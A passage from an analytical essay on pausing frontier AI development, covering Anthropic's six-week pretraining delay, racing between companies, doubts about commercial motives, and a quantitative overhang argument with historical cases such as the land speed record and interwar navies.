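The same argument applies between companies. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) supposes that AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly and a 60% chance if a rival does. Stopping alone would then be a mistake for Anthropic. But every company can believe that it is the careful one. If three companies each give themselves an 80% chance and the others 60%, all three will race, and at least two of them will be wrong.

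Amodei answers that a careful company can change how its rivals behave. When Anthropic hires someone who chose it for a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon become more interested in the practice. He admits that this works better when Anthropic is ahead and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, grants that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. But CA23 thinks the company's real strategy is to race to build the most capable AI it can control, then use its lead to do alignment research. On present evidence, CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month.

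### Suspicions of commercial motives

Others doubt that safety is the whole reason for the halts. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development. *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), a blog post, points out that a company already earning billions of dollars would benefit if its competitors stopped, because its revenue would continue during a pause. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* says that Anthropic published its article three days after filing to go public, but does not consider the article's co-author, Jack Clark, cynical.

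The November delay came 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors did not treat the delay as a serious loss. They may have expected customers to trust a more careful company, or agreed with Lifland that six weeks would do Anthropic little harm. One day's price change is not enough to tell which explanation is right, or to rule out the effect of other news.

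Some also suspect that a company might describe an ordinary gap in its schedule as a safety measure. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and was going to use its chips for the later stages of training anyway. Liu reports a similar worry about OpenAI, that laboratories might cite safety when a training run has gone badly. Outsiders could not tell either case from a real safety pause. Another commenter replied that a fake pause would be such a serious breach that an employee would probably expose it.

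OpenAI's finances make a pause for show less likely. According to Liu, its revenue rose 18% to $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, but its operating loss widened to $12.3 billion, and investors were disappointed because Anthropic was growing much faster. A company in that position has good reason to avoid delaying its most advanced models, but also to find a respectable explanation when one is late.

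The evaluators now working inside Anthropic could settle some of this by checking how the company used the chips it had set aside for pretraining. January will be a harder test than November. Amodei says Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress, but the company will be judging its own progress.

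## Whether AI progress would leap after a pause

When Anthropic starts the training run it postponed in November 2026, it will have better methods than it had then, and probably more chips. Six weeks of improvements won't matter much, but after a halt of several years, the first new model could be far more capable than any that people had learned to handle. This is the overhang argument against a pause, and it is simple enough to quantify.

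### How much a halt would store up

Three things make the largest training runs more powerful each year. Chips improve, so each dollar buys h times as much compute. Researchers find better methods, which make the same compute s times as effective. Developers increase their budgets by a factor of b.

Suppose a halt stops large training runs for T years and changes nothing else. At the end, a dollar buys h^T times as much compute as before. If research on methods has continued, a dollar buys (h × s)^T times as much effective compute, a measure that also counts better methods. (A method that halves the compute needed for a result doubles the effective compute of every chip.) If budgets have grown too, the first run after the halt can have (h × s × b)^T times the effective compute of the last run before it.

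Epoch AI has estimated that AI chips give about 30% more performance per dollar each year, so h is 1.3. Carlsmith's figure is that better methods halve the compute needed every eight months, so s is about 2.8. Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4 and for Grok 4, which came out 28 months later, imply that the compute in the largest runs grew about 24-fold, or 3.9-fold a year. Better chips account for a factor of 1.3, which leaves a factor of 3 for b. Of the three numbers, b is the roughest, because the Grok estimate is speculative and some of the growth came from longer runs.

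Without a halt, effective compute would grow about 11-fold a year at these rates, or 122-fold in two years. Some or all of that growth would still be available after a two-year halt, depending on what continued during it.

| What continues during the halt | Effective compute of the first run afterwards | Remaining delay |
|---|---|---|
| Better chips, better methods, bigger budgets | 1.69 × 8 × 9 ≈ 122 times | None |
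| Better chips and bigger budgets | 1.69 × 9 ≈ 15 times | 10 months |
| Better chips and better methods | 1.69 × 8 ≈ 13.5 times | 11 months |
| Better methods only | 8 times | 14 months |
| Better chips only | 1.7 times | 21 months |
| Nothing | No change | 24 months |

The last column compares the first run with the old trend. A 13.5-fold increase would normally take about 13 months, so a field that made it in a single training run after 24 months would still be about 11 months behind.

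Most of a leap after a two-year pause would come from bigger budgets and better methods. Cheaper chips alone would add very little, although most versions of the argument are about hardware. If chip factories stopped as well, developers could hardly use bigger budgets, because there would be no extra chips to buy. They would have their better methods and whatever chips they could divert from serving customers.

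The estimated rate at which methods improve may be out of date. If it has doubled, as METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests, methods now halve the compute needed every four months, and two years of research would multiply effective compute by 64 instead of 8. But much of that speedup seems to come from AI itself, and developers who could not train better models would not get better AI research assistants either.

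Methods are also the hardest of the three to stop. Carlsmith points out that as they improve, any compute that escapes a halt becomes more potent. For this reason, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want to restrict research as well as training. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours a halt lasting decades if necessary. Their draft treaty, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations. If research continued and efficiency kept doubling every eight months, a run at that limit two years later would achieve as much as one of 8 × 10²⁴ calculations at the start of the ban. That is about twice what they say DeepSeek used to train R1.

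Over decades, chips matter much more. The same treaty would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored buildings. If computing power per dollar grew 30% a year, the same computing power would cost about $2,600 after twenty years (500,000 ÷ 1.3^20), and inspectors would have to look for something a student could afford. The treaty would probably slow chip progress too, by removing many customers, but it would have to slow that progress a great deal to prevent this.

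### Returning to the trend or overshooting it

In every case in the table, the field at most catches up to where it would have been without a halt. It would get ahead only if the halt made one of the three factors grow faster.

During a pause, researchers with no large training runs to prepare might put more effort into improving methods. Zach Stein-Perlman doubts this in *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), written for AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI's long-run course. He thinks the staff who scale up training can't easily switch to inventing algorithms, and he asks why a company that could improve its methods faster wasn't already doing so. The efficiency of Chinese developers under the chip controls doesn't refute him, since most of it matched the general trend.

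Larger budgets seem the more likely cause of a leap. If a halt ended because one government was convinced that another was cheating, AI spending could rise far above its old trend. By the end of 1962, the Soviet Union had more than made up for the nuclear tests it had missed, but it was spending in response to a crisis.

### What would slow a restart

A company could spend nine times as much on training on the day a halt ended only if the chips were already running somewhere. If it had kept building data centres to serve its customers, it could move those chips to training quickly, as OpenAI moved chips between models within a week in August 2026. Otherwise, it would have to wait for chips, buildings and electricity.

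A pause would also deprive companies of practice. Stein-Perlman thinks a training run of 10²⁸ calculations would go better for a company that had done one of 10²⁷ a year earlier, though he doesn't know how much better. Some improvements in methods also appear only at a larger scale, so during a long halt methods would probably improve more slowly than the eight-month rate. Better models also normally bring in revenue, investors, recruits and new data, which support the next round of improvements. A company that had stopped training would miss several rounds.

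He sets out two simple models. In one, laboratories catch up with an underlying curve as soon as they are allowed to resume. In the other, they resume at the old rate, so a two-year halt delays everything by two years. He puts the truth "somewhere in the middle, but I don't know where". The table gives some idea of how wide that middle range is, and lost practice and revenue make a longer delay more likely.

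Which of these models is right also determines how much of its lead a company would lose by pausing alone. If laboratories quickly make up the progress they missed during a pause, the leader can pause for a few months and keep most of its lead. If they don't, it loses a month of its lead for every month it pauses. So a large overhang would be bad for safety after a pause by the whole field, but it would help one careful company keep its lead if it paused alone.

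Recent estimates of delay cover much smaller steps. Lifland's group expects Anthropic's postponed run to cause two or three days of delay, about 6% of the time the run is stopped. But the rest of the field keeps working during that time, so this is a poor guide to a halt that binds everyone. The group's estimates for a short wait after every new model don't help either, because such a rule never lets years of progress build up.

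A leap also requires the limit to end suddenly, or developers to find a way around it. Stein-Perlman writes that a limit on training compute could end suddenly if it expired, a court struck it down, or the government panicked about a foreign rival and repealed it. He advises lawmakers to decide in advance what will replace the limit, such as safety tests for each large training run or a limit that rises gradually.

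Raising the compute ceiling gradually after a pause would hold back some of the stored-up progress but not all of it. If the ceiling rose about fourfold a year, roughly the old rate, developers could never use the backlog of chips and money. But they could still use two years of better methods on their first run, which would be worth eight times the compute if those methods had kept halving the compute needed every eight months. Only a rule based on what models can do, rather than how much compute they used, would limit that gain.

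How much a sudden jump after a pause would matter depends on how close it brought AI to being very dangerous. Stein-Perlman thinks time is most valuable in the stage just before that, because researchers then have more powerful models to study and a clearer idea of what they are facing. A jump that ended well before that stage would therefore do less harm than one that skipped most of it.

### Heninger's search for a precedent

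The calculation describes what developers could do after a halt, but they may not do it. In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger therefore looked at what happened to other technologies, and he answered the title's question "No."

He went through several hundred graphs of technical progress. Most came from the Performance Curve Database, which has 135 entries and usually tracks the cost and output of a product over time. The others came from AI Impacts' own 21 case studies of technologies that might have progressed in jumps. He looked for a clear trend, then a pause, then fast growth back towards the trend. The pause had to have an outside cause, and the recovery had to come from better inputs, such as engines for cars or chips for AI.

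The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War moved industry to other work, and apart from a new record in 1947 it did not really resume until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958. A jet-powered car took the record in 1963, and speeds rose very fast for two years. They fell just short of the trend Heninger had extrapolated from the 1920s and 1930s, then stalled again. Record cars were also a hobby with budgets of at most millions or tens of millions of dollars, so nobody had much reason to fit a jet engine sooner.

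Optical cables look more like an overhang on a graph, with a pause and then a quick return to the trend, but nobody had halted work on them. One generation of cable needed three technical changes at once, which took engineers longer to make. Particle accelerators also progressed in bursts, as physicists exhausted one design and invented another. Heninger considered Prohibition too, since American industry improved greatly while alcohol was illegal from 1920 to 1933. He couldn't find comparable figures for production costs, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

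Readers proposed the US Navy between the world wars as an example of a leap after a pause. A 1922 treaty limited the largest warships, and few countries built many of them afterward, while aircraft kept improving. By one reader's count, the United States had the equivalent of about 7 large aircraft carriers when it entered the war and 61 by 1945, counting each small escort carrier as 30% of a large one. He concluded that a halt followed by an emergency had produced exactly the burst people fear, and that better aircraft had made each new ship more dangerous.

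Heninger looked at figures for the total tonnage of navies, which seemed to show an overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for any other great power. A naval history blogger then persuaded him not to trust the figures, because they mixed warships with support ships and were wrong by a factor of ten in places. The blogger also argued that the United States built so many carriers because it was at war, and would not otherwise have had thirty large ones in 1945.

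The two sides describe different factors in the same calculation. Almost all the growth in the fleet came from spending, while the stored-up improvement was in the aircraft themselves. The fleet is therefore a poor example of an overhang in Heninger's sense, where the recovery has to come from better inputs. It is still a fair warning about a halt that ends because someone breaks it, since governments would then find the money quickly.

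Another reader said that deep learning, the method behind today's AI, has had its own overhangs, because researchers often beat the best results soon after new hardware let them try bigger algorithms. This shows that AI can jump when hardware stops being the limit, but it is weaker evidence about what would follow a halt, because nobody had stopped the researchers.

Heninger's "No" is good evidence that leaps don't automatically follow a pause. It is weaker evidence about AI, because he doesn't say how many of the technologies in his graphs were ever halted by outsiders while their inputs kept improving. If only a handful were, finding one partial overhang among them is not reassuring. Stein-Perlman doubted that a good historical comparison existed.

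### Why a halt might end slowly, or not at all

Heninger attributes the lack of examples partly to politics. The coalition that won a temporary ban still exists when the ban is due to end, and the banned industry has less money to fight with. Governments that do lift bans usually leave some rules behind. He cites the recombinant DNA moratorium, which gave way to rules that were stricter for some experiments.

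A ban also leads investors and foreign governments to think the technology is not the next big thing. Money can come back quickly when the ban ends, but students will have chosen other careers. Finally, he doubts that chips would keep improving at the old pace if some of their biggest buyers had to stop. That point was stronger in 2023 than it is now, because companies would still need chips to serve their existing customers during a pause on training.

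He uses nuclear power to show that people don't expect overhangs in other technologies. American reactors were getting cheaper in the 1960s until safety rules reversed the trend. Advocates of nuclear power hope that lighter rules would cut construction costs tenfold, but nobody predicts the millionfold fall needed to return costs to their 1960s trend.

Some people oppose a pause for the same reasons that others doubt a leap. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, the pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) argues that only better chips and rising investment drive AI progress, and that investment depends on momentum. In this view, a pause would probably cause an "AI winter", a long slump in funding, and leave progress to depend on chips alone. In the table, that is a drop from the top row to the fifth. Wolajacy thinks never building superintelligence would be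 worse than running a moderate risk of extinction.

Investors are nervous about AI. In *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage*, Cahn (2026) wrote at the end of November that AI shares were "nosediving" because spending on data centres had become unsustainable, although the technology was improving quickly. He invests in young companies, so he has an interest in being optimistic about the technology. If a slump can begin without a pause, a slump during a pause would not prove that the pause caused it.

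Matthew Barnett worries more about law than money. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), he estimated a 10% to 50% chance that open-ended limits would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. His best example is Germany, which announced a three-month nuclear moratorium after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and turned it into a complete phase-out. The last German reactors closed in 2023. The example isn't clear-cut, because the moratorium partly revived an earlier decision. Germany had passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002 and had postponed the closures only months before the accident.

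Katja Grace, who co-founded AI Impacts, thinks there is little risk that AI progress would not restart for an extremely long time. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) compares the worry to someone on fire who won't let her put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She argues that if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, "you're probably not going to forget about it", and later generations can decide for themselves. She also thinks the harm from stopping too much is tiny compared with the harm from stopping too little.

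Grace argues convincingly that a pause would be unlikely to last forever, because every capable country would have to keep choosing it while the computing power needed to break it got cheaper every year. She is less convincing that a pause would not last ten or twenty years, which is what Barnett fears. Most of Japan's reactors were still not running 15 years after Fukushima, although the country needed the electricity. Whether a delay of that length would be a disaster depends on how dangerous AI is and how much good it would have done in the meantime, and people who disagree about a pause usually disagree about those things already.

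Her argument is also in tension with Heninger's. If AI is too valuable for anyone to forget, investors and engineers will be waiting for the halt to end, and a leap becomes more likely. If they lose interest, the leap will be smaller, but there will be a real chance of a lost decade. Opponents of a pause who predict both a leap and an AI winter have the same problem, unless they mean pauses of different lengths. A year is probably too short for a field's researchers to disperse, though twenty years is probably long enough.

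In *AI pause the case for ASAP* (mid-2026), Grace added that pausing once would make it much easier to pause again, because the machinery would exist and people would know it could be done. Several commenters were unconvinced. One said that pandemic lockdowns seemed to leave many people more hostile to further lockdowns. Another expected campaigners to ask first for access to the laboratories, then for an end to development, and finally for a permanent ban. If Grace is right, a first pause could be short, so less progress would build up during it, and governments could pause again if the restart went badly.

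Some proposed pauses include conditions for restarting. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving defends a version in which one company stops training its most capable models and resumes if others don't follow. The company keeps its researchers but moves them to alignment and products. Irving admits that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were following, and that companies aren't used to making such judgments.

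Under Irving's plan the company keeps its staff and income, so it would almost certainly be able to restart. It would also accumulate almost everything in the top row of the table, except any research on methods it had agreed to stop. Over a pause of a few months, little would accumulate. For a pause of years, the company would need a limit on its first training runs as well as a promise to resume.
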